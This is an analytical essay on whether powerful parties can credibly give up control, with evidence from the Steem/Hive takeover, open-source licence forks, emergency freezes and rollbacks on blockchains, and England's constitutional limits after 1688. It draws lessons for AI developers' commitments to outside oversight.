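Steem was a social media blockchain with more than a million users. Coin holders elected 20 validators, who could change the rules if 17 of them agreed. The founding company, Steemit, had created about 20% of the coins for itself and promised not to vote with them. In early 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the TRON blockchain, bought the company and acquired the coins. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses Steem's public records to reconstruct the fight that followed.

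Nobody had settled whether Steemit's promise bound its buyer, so on 24 February the validators enforced it in software by blocking votes and transfers from the reserved coins. On 2 March, Sun's side replaced all 20 validators within an hour, and the new ones lifted the block.

Sun needed other people's votes to do this. According to The Block's *Tron takeover?*, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex turned more than 42 million coins they held for customers into voting power. The Block's *Steem community plans hard fork to expel Justin Sun's Steemit* (2020) reports that Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, acknowledged approving the change but said his company stayed neutral on how blockchains are run. Li and colleagues point out that users had long known about these large holdings but had assumed that neither Steemit nor the exchanges would vote with them.

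The voting rules let the winning side take every seat, because each holder could vote for up to 30 candidates with the full weight of their coins. If the community has 40 coins and a buyer has 41, the buyer's 20 candidates each get 41 votes and take all 20 seats. Li and colleagues suggest letting each holder vote for only one candidate. The community could then put 10 coins behind each of four candidates, enough to block any change that needs 17 of the 20 validators. To push out one of those four, the buyer would need 17 candidates with more than 10 votes each, which would take more than 170 coins instead of 41.

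Promises not to vote with reserved coins are also weak at other organisations. Of the 48 that Pahari and colleagues examined, one allows voting registration for coins in its own treasury, and five allow it for coins that employees or others have not yet earned.

Steem's former validators and developers gave up trying to win back the system and launched a copy, Hive, on 20 March, 18 days after the takeover. *Announcing the Launch of Hive Blockchain* told users they could log in with their old keys and find their posts and balances already there. Hive left out the coins that Steemit had reserved for itself, and it made holders wait 30 days before they could vote with newly committed coins. The same delay on Steem would have given its community time to respond to the exchanges. CoinDesk (2020) reports that Binance and Huobi now supported the fork, so their customers received the new coins too.

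Hive's founders also gave no coins to people who had actively and publicly supported what the founders called centralisation. Users who replied to the announcement repeatedly asked for a list of the excluded accounts. The founders chose whom to exclude at their own discretion, though nobody had elected them to run the new system.

Li and colleagues measured how many of the largest voters it took to account for half of all new blocks. It took 49 before the takeover and only two on the day of it. After the split, it took 29 on Hive and five on Steem. The community had escaped and kept most of its leaders, with 25 of Hive's 27 leading validators carrying on after the takeover. But Li and colleagues suggest that nobody won with respect to decentralization, since power was more concentrated on both sides than before the takeover.

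In May 2020, Steem's new validators punished people who had left by changing the rules again and seizing 23.6 million coins, worth about $6.3 million, from 64 accounts. Somebody diverted the coins to the exchange Bittrex, hoping to return them to their owners. But Bittrex decided to send them to the account named in the new rules because it took the blockchain's record as final, according to CoinDesk's *Caught Up in Steem Squabble, Bittrex to Return Tokens*. This is the danger Hirschman described. Once the critics had moved to Hive, few people on Steem had both the votes and the will to protect what the critics had left behind.

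### Forks after a change of licence

Ordinary software companies face the same threat when they publish their code. Redis is a database that many websites use to fetch data quickly. Its licence was permissive for years, and in 2018 its creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, wrote that it would stay that way. He stepped down as project leader in 2020. In March 2024 the company behind Redis adopted more restrictive licences for new versions, mainly to stop cloud companies from selling the software as a service without paying.

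When Redis changed its licence, the company couldn't withdraw the old one from versions it had already published. Eight days later, the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a fork of the last permissively licensed version, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Several experienced Redis developers ran it, and most customers could switch without rewriting their own programs. A few engineers decided, without a vote, to continue the work, and their employers paid for it.

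In May 2025 Redis again offered an open-source licence, though a stricter one than before. Its chief executive said the 2024 change had hurt relations with the community but had achieved its aim, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own version. Both projects have continued. Valkey released version 9.0 in October 2025, and Amazon and Google sell Valkey as a service.

Other companies have given up less. Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, restricted its licence in 2021 and restored an open-source option in 2024, after Amazon created a fork called OpenSearch. HashiCorp restricted the licence of its Terraform software in 2023 and didn't reverse the decision when a fork called OpenTofu appeared. The database company MongoDB restricted its licence in 2018 and faced no comparable fork. Amazon built its own imitation instead, and MongoDB kept growing.

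### When leaving worked

| Episode | Who decided | How fast | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, 2016 | Leading developers, then miners and exchanges | 33 days | 4.5% of ether in the vote; about 85% of miners followed | Leaders reversed the theft; a minority kept the old chain |
| Bitcoin, 2017 | Users, developers and traders, by refusing to follow | Under six months | Companies with about 83% of mining power on the losing side; no count of users | The companies abandoned bigger blocks |
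| Steem takeover, 2020 | Sun and three exchanges | Under an hour | A handful of very large accounts | The buyer took control |
| Hive, 2020 | Former validators and developers | 18 days | 25 of the 27 leading validators carried on | The community left with its accounts and most of its leaders |
| Redis and Valkey, 2024 | One company, then a few engineers and cloud companies | Eight days | No vote | Both continue; Redis partly reversed its decision |

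The founders of Hive and Valkey could legally copy everything they needed, and the people who knew how to run each system moved together. Users had to do little to switch. Large companies supported both forks, by listing Hive's coins or by hosting and developing Valkey. Neither fork kept the old name, which supports Dricot and Pereira's view that a name alone doesn't stop people from leaving. Ethereum Classic also copied everything, but most of the developers and users stayed with the leaders.

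The threat of a split does not always restrain a leader, even when opponents can leave successfully. Sun and Redis both went ahead with their plans although opponents could copy the system, and both then lost much of the community they had wanted to control or charge. The threat changed the decision beforehand only in Bitcoin's case. However, these episodes probably understate the threat's effect, because a founder who quietly drops a plan for fear of a split leaves no dispute to study.

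People on every side of these disputes also used forks. Ethereum's developers changed the rules to take money back from a thief. Steem's validators forked to freeze a buyer's coins, and the buyer's validators forked to free them. The community then forked to leave, and Steem's new validators forked to seize coins from people who had left. The ability to fork helps whoever can persuade miners, exchanges and software maintainers to follow, and a founder is often well placed to do that.

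Founders can set rules in advance that give members a right to leave. Nouns DAO, an organisation whose members jointly own a pool of ether, let dissatisfied members split off with their share of the money. When a group did so in 2023, the new organisation's treasury fell from 16,750 to 7,700 ether in three days, according to Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days*. Many members had joined the fork to cash out, and some had bought in for less than their share of the treasury was worth in order to profit from the difference. The right to leave protected the minority's money but did much less to create a lasting alternative to the original leaders.

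### What a fork of an AI system would keep

Suppose Meta changes how it runs an open-weight model, and some users decide to continue without Meta. They keep the weights they have already downloaded, and if the licence allows it, they can train the model further and offer it to the public. They can rent machines from hosting companies that already run the model. Their version could be as good as Meta's for a few months.

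The group would then start to fall behind. Valkey could keep up with Redis because it mainly needed skilled programmers, and their employers were willing to pay for their work. To keep up with a frontier developer, the group would have to train a successor to its model, which very few outsiders could afford. It would lack Meta's computers and private training data, and it would probably have few of the staff who know how to combine them.

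A fork would also lose most of the user data. Hive could recreate every account overnight because a blockchain's records are public. Conversations with an AI model are private, and a developer that gave all of them to a breakaway group would betray its users. Some services let people download their own history, but each person must do this separately and then find another service that can use it. A business would also have to test the fork and connect it to its other software.

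Critics of a closed developer are even less able to split off, because they don't have the weights. They can move to a competitor, which is exit in Hirschman's original sense. This puts pressure on the developer's prices and quality, since customers notice both. It is less likely to protect a promise about who controls the system, because a breach does most customers no immediate harm, and they may gain from a faster or less cautious developer.

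Skilled staff have the most credible threat to leave. OpenAI's employees met nearly all the conditions for such a threat in 2023, when Microsoft offered them both jobs and computing power, but they used it to bring a leader back. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI about three years earlier, partly over safety. They took their knowledge but no model, and needed about two years and a lot of investors' money before they released Claude. Their departure gave customers an alternative, but it also removed some of OpenAI's most safety-minded people. It is hard to show that their leaving made OpenAI more careful.

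The successful forks also had sponsors who stood to gain. Cloud companies paid for Valkey because the new licence threatened their business, and Hive's founders were protecting their own coins and positions. If an AI developer breaks a promise to accept outside oversight, the harm falls on the public, and no company has a similar reason to spend billions on a replacement.

A developer could make a split easier by agreeing in advance to give a breakaway group the weights, the training code and a fixed amount of computing time. An independent body would have to hold these from the start, or the developer could refuse to hand them over in a dispute. The agreement would also have to define a breakaway group, since a competitor might otherwise claim the same package.

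Even a well-designed right to leave has the same drawback as publishing weights, because a group that has left does not have to accept a later repair. Ethereum's repair had no effect on Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the stolen coins.

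## When crises return decisions to a few people: emergency interventions on blockchains

Ethereum's developers had 33 days to organise their repair in 2016 because the DAO's rules stopped the thief from withdrawing the money sooner. Few communities get that long now. Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* (2026) reports that the security firm Blockaid studied 60 attacks and found that thieves moved the money in a median of 17 minutes. Victims got back 0.8% of the $1.18 billion stolen.

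Thousands of token holders can't hold a vote in 17 minutes, so many blockchains that claim to have spread control widely still let a few people stop transactions or freeze accounts. How those few people use that power is the best available evidence on whether dispersed control survives an emergency.

### Who intervenes, and how well it works

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) is the main study of these powers. Elem and Talmon collected 705 thefts and failures from 2016 to 2026 and excluded those that no intervention could have stopped, such as the collapse of badly designed currencies. That left 601 technical attacks, with losses of $9.6 billion. People used emergency powers in 130 of these attacks.

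Those 130 attacks account for $7.51 billion, or 78% of the losses. The average loss was about $58 million where somebody intervened and $4 million where nobody did. Larger projects are probably more likely to have emergency powers, which would explain part of the gap. But the gap also fits the concern that people are more tempted to take control when more is at stake.

Elem and Talmon then checked incident reports, security databases and official post-mortems, and found 52 interventions whose timing, decision-maker and outcome they could verify. They sorted these into three categories by who had the authority to act. Key holders are a fixed group, such as a project's core team, whose digital keys trigger the intervention. A delegated council has limited emergency powers and usually has to account for their use afterwards. A full vote is a formal ballot or a broadly coordinated decision by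 the community.

| Who decided | Verified cases | Typical time to contain the damage | Average success score | Money protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Delegated council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| Full vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

The figures are good evidence that small groups act faster. But the key holders took 30 minutes, longer than the 17 minutes that the thieves in Blockaid's study needed. This may help explain the key holders' low success score, though the two studies cover different attacks.

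The evidence that councils do better than key holders is much weaker. With nine cases, changing a single score from 0 to 100% moves the average by 11 percentage points, and the distinction between the groups is unclear. Elem and Talmon count a halt by BNB Chain's validators as a decision by key holders, but list similar coordination after the 2021 theft from Poly Network under councils. The Poly Network thief returned $611 million, which is more than two thirds of the councils' total if that total includes it.

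### Why the score for full votes is misleading

The 87.8% figure is the average of five scores: 100% each for Ethereum's DAO fork, a fork of Gnosis Chain and a vote at the lending system MakerDAO; 73% for Sui; and 66% for a blocklist on VeChain. It doesn't mean that 87.8% of votes stopped an attack, and hardly any of these votes took place while a thief was still taking money.

On Gnosis Chain and Sui, validators had frozen the stolen funds before anyone voted on returning them. Sui's thief took $220 million and validators froze $162 million of it, about 73%, so the score seems to measure what the freeze saved. MakerDAO's voters changed some settings after a digital dollar lost its fixed value. The DAO's thief had to wait weeks to withdraw the money.

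Suppose thieves attack ten systems, and a council freezes all the money in five cases and none in the others. Voters then return the money in those five. The council's success rate is 50% and the voters' is 100%, but without the council the voters would have had nothing to return. Votes also rarely take place when the money has already gone, so the failures that would lower their average never enter the data. Elem and Talmon describe the five cases in their data as a small, mixed set that is more about recovery than containment.

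### The cost of having the power and the cost of waiting

Elem and Talmon express the choice between these arrangements as a formula. For an arrangement m and possible attacks h, the expected cost is

C(m) + Σ Pr(h) × [T(m) × D(h) + B(m)].

C is the ongoing harm to a project from having the power to intervene, even if nobody uses it, because users trust the system less. Pr(h) is the probability of an attack, T is the time it takes to respond, D is the damage per unit of time, and B is the one-time disruption that the intervention causes.

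A hypothetical lending service holds $200 million, which a thief could drain at $1 million a minute. Stopping the service would cause $5 million of disruption. Key holders could stop it in 30 minutes and a council in 75, but a vote would finish only after all the money was gone. The standing cost is $12 million a year for key holders, $4 million for a council and nothing for a vote. If the chance of an attack that year is 10%, the council's expected cost is 4 + 0.1 × (75 + 5) = $12 million, the lowest of the three.

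| Chance of an attack | Key holders | Council | Full vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $12.7 million | $5.6 million | **$4.1 million** |
| 10% | $15.5 million | **$12.0 million** | $20.5 million |
| 30% | **$22.5 million** | $28.0 million | $61.5 million |

A change in the estimated danger alone can change which arrangement is best, so people who want power have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Outsiders will struggle to correct them because the estimate depends mostly on rare disasters. Fewer than 50 attacks caused about 80% of the losses that Elem and Talmon studied. An AI developer usually knows more about its model's dangers than anyone else, so it has a large influence over how much emergency power seems reasonable.

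The standing cost is also hard to measure. Elem and Talmon calculate it by multiplying a project's market value by a discount for the arrangement and by (1 − s), where s runs from −1 for a hostile community to +1 for a supportive one. A program that scored the wording of 271 posts gave an average of 0.028, almost neutral. Nobody observes the discount directly, and the paper describes such quantities as aids to thinking.

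Market value also leaves out harm to people who own no part of the system, which is a more basic problem. Elem and Talmon note that an override can raise the value of a blockchain meant for regulated businesses. Investors might likewise pay more for an AI company whose founders could retake control in a crisis. The formula would count that as a benefit, even if the public bore the risk.

### When a few people acted

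In October 2022 an attacker exploited BNB Chain's bridge, a program that moves coins between blockchains, and created BNB coins worth about $570 million. The chain's 26 active validators agreed to stop producing blocks, which blocked every user, including the attacker. By then roughly $100 million had left the chain. When the validators restarted it, the new software blacklisted the attacker's addresses.

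Sui's validators acted more narrowly in May 2025, after a thief robbed the exchange Cetus. They blocked only transactions from two of the thief's addresses. Cetus then asked for a vote on a software change that would recover the frozen $162 million. The Sui Foundation abstained, and 90.9% of the stake (the coins that count in such votes) supported the change. The money went to a wallet that required approval from four of six key holders to spend it. The key holders represented Cetus, the Foundation and a security firm.

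The largest case came on 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether and Circle, companies that issue digital dollars, froze about $1.8 billion of it within 40 minutes. The thieves kept about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them. In its *Security Incident Update*, Binance put the total frozen at about $3 billion and said it would cover all losses itself.

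Some of the stolen coins were on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Its Security Council has 12 elected members, nine of whom must agree to an emergency action. About four hours after the theft began, the council moved the coins out of the thieves' reach. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) explains that the council temporarily changed a contract on Ethereum, used the new version to transfer the coins to a frozen address, and then restored the old version. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, values the coins at $30 million.

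The council could freeze the coins but left their release to token holders. Binance expected that process to take about 49 days, including a week of discussion, a preliminary vote, a two-week binding vote and several waiting periods. By December, holders of 160.6 million ARB tokens had voted in favour, more than the required minimum of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Those tokens were roughly 1.6% of the total supply of about 10 billion.

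Validators on Cronos, a blockchain backed by Crypto.com, went further in August 2026 after an attack on the lending platform Tectonic. They discarded 11,000 blocks, erasing about two hours of everyone's transactions, according to Daodu (2026) in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*. White reports in *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network* that the attacker had already moved about $6 million to Ethereum, where Cronos's validators had no power.

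### When Ethereum refused

In 2017, 587 Ethereum wallets made by the company Parity relied on a shared program. That November a user took ownership of the program and deleted it. Nobody gained anything, but the wallets' owners could no longer move about 514,000 ether, worth more than $150 million. Much of it belonged to a project led by Gavin Wood, a co-founder of both Parity and Ethereum.

A Parity employee proposed a fork to restore the deleted program. In an informal vote in April 2018, with votes weighted by ether, 55% opposed the proposal and 39% supported it. Ethereum's developers didn't adopt it, and the ether locked by the deletion is still inaccessible.

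The repair would have been relatively easy. Because the frozen ether could not move, no later transactions depended on it, and the developers could take as long as they wanted. But the lack of a deadline also weakened the argument for an exception, because waiting made nothing worse and opponents could argue at length about the precedent. Parity's users had lost access to only about 0.5% of all ether and threatened nobody, whereas the DAO's thief would have ended up with about 5%.

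In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. Arthur Hayes, a founder of another exchange, asked Buterin whether he would support rolling Ethereum back to its state before the theft. Tim Beiko, who coordinated meetings of Ethereum's core developers, explained that this wasn't realistic because Bybit's thieves, unlike the DAO's thief, could move the money at once. Within days, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) described funds spread over thousands of addresses on several blockchains.

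Ethereum's users had also made many other payments and trades since the theft from Bybit. A rollback would have undone these too, but if someone had sold ether for dollars or for coins on another blockchain, the buyer would have lost the ether without getting the dollars or coins back. The number of honest people who would lose money grew with every block. Bybit also borrowed and bought enough ether to replace what the thieves had taken, so its customers had little reason to demand a rescue.

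### What separated the two groups

| Case | Time to act | Who had to cooperate | Effect on other users | Who bore the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB Chain, 2022 | Minutes to hours | 26 validators | Everyone had to wait | BNB holders, through newly created coins | Halt and blacklist |
| Sui, 2025 | Minutes to hours | Enough validators to block two addresses | Very little | The users of one exchange | Freeze, then a vote to return the money |
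| Cronos, 2026 | About two hours | The chain's validators | They lost two hours of transactions | Users of a lending platform | Rollback |
| Arbitrum and Binance, 2026 | Hours | Nine of 12 council members | None reported | Binance | Freeze, then a vote on release |
| Parity, 2017–18 | No limit | Developers, miners and exchanges across Ethereum | Very little | 587 wallets | Refusal |
| Bybit, 2025 | Minutes | Thousands of independent operators | They would have lost all later transactions | Bybit | Refusal |

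The number of people who had to cooperate fits the outcomes best. Every intervention except the DAO fork needed only a group small enough to agree within hours, while both refusals took place on a system where developers had to persuade a large, scattered community. The DAO fork shows that such a community can sometimes be persuaded, but in that case developers had several weeks and the threat was much greater.

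The other differences between the cases explain the decisions less consistently. Ethereum refused Parity's repair, which would hardly have affected anyone else, while Cronos's validators accepted the loss of two hours of other people's transactions. The victim's wealth can't be decisive either, because Arbitrum's council acted for Binance, which could afford to cover its own losses and soon promised to do so. With only six cases that differ in many ways, no single explanation is certain.

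Narrow interventions seem to work at least as well as broad ones. In Elem and Talmon's verified cases, actions against particular accounts or functions had an average success score of 43.5%, compared with 40.4% for actions against a whole application or blockchain. Narrow interventions can still fail. When the blockchain Sonic froze a thief's address in November 2025, the thief used previously signed permissions to move funds through another address, and 78.5% of the money was lost.

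An AI model that runs on its developer's own servers resembles BNB Chain more than Ethereum, because one company can stop it without asking anyone. Spreading the servers among many independent owners would make it harder for the developer to retake control, but it would also slow an urgent shutdown. If the model has already leaked private records or helped someone attack a power grid, the owners can't undo the harm by agreeing to change the software.

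### Voting power concentrates without a crisis

Axelsen, Jensen and Ross (2022) point out in *When is a DAO Decentralized?* that most token-governed organisations begin with a small group that promises to spread control later. Often a few people never give up control, so an emergency does not return it to them. Pahari and colleagues found that in 39 of the 48 organisations they examined, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power.

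Some of this concentration comes from rules meant to keep attackers out. Neutron, a blockchain that was being wound down, let anyone buy influence through its tokens. In September 2026 someone spent $20,200 on them and won a vote that gave them control of applications holding $9.5 million. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that validators then paused Neutron and the larger Cosmos Hub, and moved the attacker's coins on the Hub to a wallet controlled by several validator companies.

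One defence is to require voters to lock up their tokens, so that an attacker can't buy votes, do damage and sell the tokens before their price falls. In Pahari and colleagues' sample, no organisation that used such locks had suffered this kind of attack. But in some of these organisations, voters have to lock their tokens for up to four years to get full voting power. Many holders avoid this by giving their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, pays out most of the income and keeps the votes. One intermediary, Convex, has 53% of the voting power in the exchange Curve, and another, Aura, has 65% in the exchange Balancer.

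Holders also lose votes by leaving their tokens with trading platforms. In 14 of the 36 organisations that require registration, exchanges and lending services held more tokens than voters had registered. These platforms usually don't vote, but they can, as happened on Steem. Binance registered as a voter at the exchange Uniswap in 2022, then withdrew after an outcry and called the registration a mistake.

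Delegation, which lets holders assign their votes to somebody more active, has a mixed record. In about a fifth of the organisations, it raised the ten largest voters' share of the voting power by over 5 percentage points. In about 40% of those that allowed delegation, it made almost no difference. Pahari and colleagues recommend letting holders divide their votes among several delegates. The one organisation that already allowed this was the only one where delegation had spread power more widely.

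If voting power was already concentrated before a crisis, a vote held afterwards may be a weaker check on an emergency council than the number of eligible voters suggests. This is the case when ten holders can approve whatever the council has done. The vote is still a check if those holders are independent of the council, but readers often can't tell this from public records because one person may own several accounts.

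### Whether people gave the powers back

People who intervene in a blockchain during a crisis have often given back the money they froze or otherwise took, but there is much less evidence that they give up the ability to take it again.

The clearest example of a team trying to give up emergency powers is StakeWise, a service that issues tokens backed by locked-up ether. After a theft in November 2025, the seven parties who shared control of its emergency keys destroyed the tokens in the thief's wallet and issued new ones to StakeWise, recovering $20.7 million. The team then started a vote on renouncing this power. It would receive credit for giving the power up, but it had just shown how useful the power was, which made the decision harder than a promise made before any crisis.

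Balancer lost much more in the same series of attacks because it had let its emergency powers expire. The developers had set a fixed period during which they could pause each version of its trading pools. That period had ended for older pools, so nobody could stop the theft. It was still running for newer pools, so the team paused them and contained the loss. Under emergency rules from 2024, a newer version of Balancer already gave such powers to a dedicated council.

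Elem and Talmon conclude that a pause power should end only after a system has passed specific security tests, and that councils should have to seek regular renewal of their mandates. The first suggestion makes sense for code that stops changing, but it suits AI models less well, because each new model brings new dangers and a developer could always say the tests weren't finished. Regular renewal avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on finishing the tests.

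Arbitrum's council kept its general power and used it repeatedly. In April 2026 it froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, after a $292 million theft from the service Kelp DAO, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* adds that law enforcement had supplied information about the thief's identity. 채 (2026) reports in *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동* that on 2 October the council blocked new contracts of one type because it feared attacks by AI, though no theft had occurred. The freeze after the Binance theft followed four weeks later.

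The council acted narrowly each time. It left existing contracts running in October and let token holders decide what to do with frozen money. But it had moved from responding to a theft to preventing one it expected, which requires much more judgement about when an emergency exists. Its members face elections, but no rule requires them to win a larger majority each time they extend a measure, as Ackerman's scheme would.

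Other blockchains have software that lets them intervene. Elem and Talmon cite a Bybit scan of 166 networks, which found that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add this ability with minor changes. VeChain, one of the networks scanned, objected that its blocklist came from a community vote, not from a hidden administrator's key. The objection is fair, but validators who can enforce a blocklist after a vote could technically enforce another without a vote.

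Ethereum's history shows that one intervention doesn't have to lead to more. Its community didn't repeat the DAO fork for Parity or Bybit, although no formal rule prevented it. The operators were still numerous and independent, and they knew from the first split how damaging another might be.

Cardano's founders, by contrast, planned their withdrawal without a crisis. Talmon and Elem report that one founding company produced all blocks until 2020 and coordinated upgrades until 2024, when elected representatives, validators and a constitutional committee took over. Changing the constitution now requires 67% of the representatives' votes, 51% of the validators' votes and the committee's approval. These changes transferred formal power, but nobody knows how well the transfer would hold in an emergency that left no time to assemble those majorities.

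### Conditions that predict recentralization

Three conditions rest on data from many systems:

- Harm spreads faster than a large group can decide. Key holders typically acted in about half an hour and full votes took days or weeks, though the data include only five votes.
- The possible loss is large. Interventions were concentrated in the costliest attacks, but this may partly reflect which projects had emergency powers.
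- Taking part in votes is costly or inconvenient. Registration, long lock-ups and tokens left with exchanges had already reduced the number of effective voters in most of the 48 organisations, before any emergency.

Four others rest on a few cases and are less certain:

- A small group can stop the system by itself, as on BNB Chain and Arbitrum.
- The harm continues while people debate. Parity's loss didn't grow, and its proposed rescue failed.
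- The intervention leaves most users alone, as on Sui. Cronos is a counterexample.
- The people who intervened keep the means to do it again and don't need anyone's approval to renew it.

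## What national constitutions show about rulers who bind themselves

National constitutions are the hardest test of whether a powerful party can make a promise that others have reason to believe. Courts can restrain the people who hold emergency keys to a blockchain, but a national ruler often commands the police and appoints the judges, so no higher authority can hold that ruler to a promise. Some limits on rulers have nevertheless lasted for centuries.

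### England after 1688

In England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced King James II with William of Orange and his wife Mary, and put new limits on the Crown. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) is the classic account of why those limits held.

Earlier kings had been unreliable borrowers who forced their subjects to lend. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year. When the year ended, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders didn't get their money back until 1628. A king who wanted to borrow again had a reason to repay, but he cared much less about his future credit when he might lose his throne in a war. North and Weingast conclude that reputation alone fails when a ruler's survival is at stake. In the earlier inequality, such a threat reduces L, the loss from breaking a promise, and increases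 G, the gain from breaking it.

After 1688 the Crown could no longer raise taxes without Parliament, make law by proclamation, run its own courts or dismiss judges who ruled against it. Parliament also gained the right to audit spending. In return, it gave William enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. The agreement was self-enforcing, meaning that each party with power had an interest in respecting it.

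Parliament could punish a breach because it controlled taxes and its supporters had already removed two kings, Charles I and James II. Lenders could also punish a breach from 1694, when many began lending through the new Bank of England. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, so a government that defaulted on an old loan would have found it hard to keep using a new one.

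North and Weingast also explain why Parliament didn't abuse its power the way the king had. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could approve it, and independent courts protected property against both. When a developer hands control to a trust or foundation, the recipient may likewise abuse that control unless somebody can check the recipient.

The English government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% interest on its first long-term loans in 1693, between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and 3% in the 1730s. Lenders were offering far more money at lower rates, which suggests that they had come to trust the government.

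### Whether lenders believed the promise

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, challenged this reading. They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, and Britain paid at least as much to borrow as European states with weaker property protections. They conclude that financial markets don't reward such reforms in the short run. If they are right, a developer that gives up control may have to wait decades before outsiders trust it more.

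Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that interest rates are a poor measure of trust and that the amount lent is a better one. A lender who distrusts a king will mainly lend less rather than charge more, because a higher rate gives the king more to gain by defaulting. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, but had £29.6 million of it by 1715.

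Li (2019), in *The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market*, found more direct evidence in the debts on which Charles II had defaulted in 1672. When Parliament later authorised payment, buyers accepted a lower yield on this debt than they had when Charles himself was paying interest. Investors apparently trusted Parliament's promise more than the king's.

The war with France also raised the government's need for money, so trust doesn't explain the whole increase in borrowing. But however much money the government needed, it still had to find willing lenders, and on this narrower point the evidence favours North and Weingast. Quinn, in *The Glorious Revolution of 1688*, accepts that the new balance of power made the government's promises more credible, but considers broader economic claims about the Revolution more contentious.

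Scholars also disagree about which reform bound the English king. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, argues that the Bill of Rights of 1689 was insignificant, and Cox accepts that on taxation it mostly repeated old rights. Cox thinks the important change was that Parliament stopped granting kings most of their revenue for life. It gave William the customs duties for six months, then another six, then a year, and later for four and five years.

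Cox measures how much this mattered with the formula

T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T),

where T is the yearly revenue that Parliament could end, n is the number of years before it could do so, P is the king's permanent revenue and r is the rate at which he discounts the future. Early in his reign, William had an income of about £2.9 million a year, of which at most £0.7 million was permanent. With n = 1 and r = 10%, the result is (2.2 ÷ 1.1) ÷ 2.9, or 69%. For James II it was 7%.

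Cox also doubts that the threat of dethroning a king was important. Removing a king was dangerous, and cutting off his money during a war could lose the war. Parliament gradually learned to force out his advising ministers instead. A small punishment can be a more believable threat than a large one because it is less dangerous to impose.

A developer could accept a similar arrangement by letting an outside body grant it computing power for six months at a time. Most safeguards that AI companies have adopted require somebody to act against the developer, but here the developer would lose access if the outside body did nothing. The body would have great power over the developer, so it would need checks of its own.

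### Binding oneself and binding others

William accepted these limits from a Parliament whose money he needed, so it is doubtful that he bound himself. The philosopher Jon Elster came to have the same doubt about constitutions in general. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he compared adopting a constitution to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he withdrew much of the comparison, having come to agree with the historian Jens Arup Seip that people in politics try to bind others, not themselves. A majority that writes a constitution usually restrains its opponents and its successors. Elster added that a constitution may not bind anyone, because there is nobody outside a society to enforce it.

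Rulers do sometimes bind themselves. In 1791 the members of France's constituent assembly barred themselves from sitting in the next legislature. But Robespierre, who proposed the rule, led only a small minority in the assembly, and the rule removed his many rivals along with him. He kept his influence through the Jacobin political club. The new legislature, full of inexperienced members, lasted less than a year.

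Elster's doubt is useful for testing a developer's promise, because a founder can give up a power that only investors or later managers would have used. Anthropic's structure limits its investors much more tightly than its founders. A promise that mainly binds others can still protect the public, but it is weak evidence that the founders have restrained themselves.

### Why limits depend on agreement about a breach

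If constitutions mostly bind others, someone has to be able to resist a ruler who ignores the constitution. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can often survive opposition from one group but not from several at once, so each group wants to resist only if it expects the others to join.

*The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) explores the problem using a model of one sovereign and two citizens. In an invented version, groups A and B each own 8 units, and the ruler breaks the constitution by taking 3 from each. A group that resists loses 1 unit. Resistance succeeds only if both groups resist, and they then recover what the ruler took. Each cell in the table gives A's result first and B's second.

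| | B resists | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | 7, 7 | 4, 5 |
| A does nothing | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

Resisting leaves A with 7 if B also resists and 4 if B does nothing, while doing nothing leaves A with 5 either way. B faces the same choice, so joint resistance and joint surrender are both stable. A will resist if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to join. A ruler who foresees joint resistance gains nothing by taking the money, so the ruler respects the limit and neither A nor B has to resist.

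A cleverer ruler takes 3 from A and leaves B alone. B keeps 8 if it does nothing and 7 if it helps A. It has reason to help only if it fears that it will be next and that A will refuse to rescue a group that once abandoned it. B loses 1 now if it helps but protects itself against losing 3 later, so helping is worthwhile if its chance of being next is above one third.

The ruler can still keep B from resisting by giving it 2 of the 3 taken from A. B then has 10 if it stays quiet and 7 if it resists, and the risk of losing 3 later can't outweigh that difference. A developer that raises its share price by breaking a promise similarly rewards every employee who owns shares.

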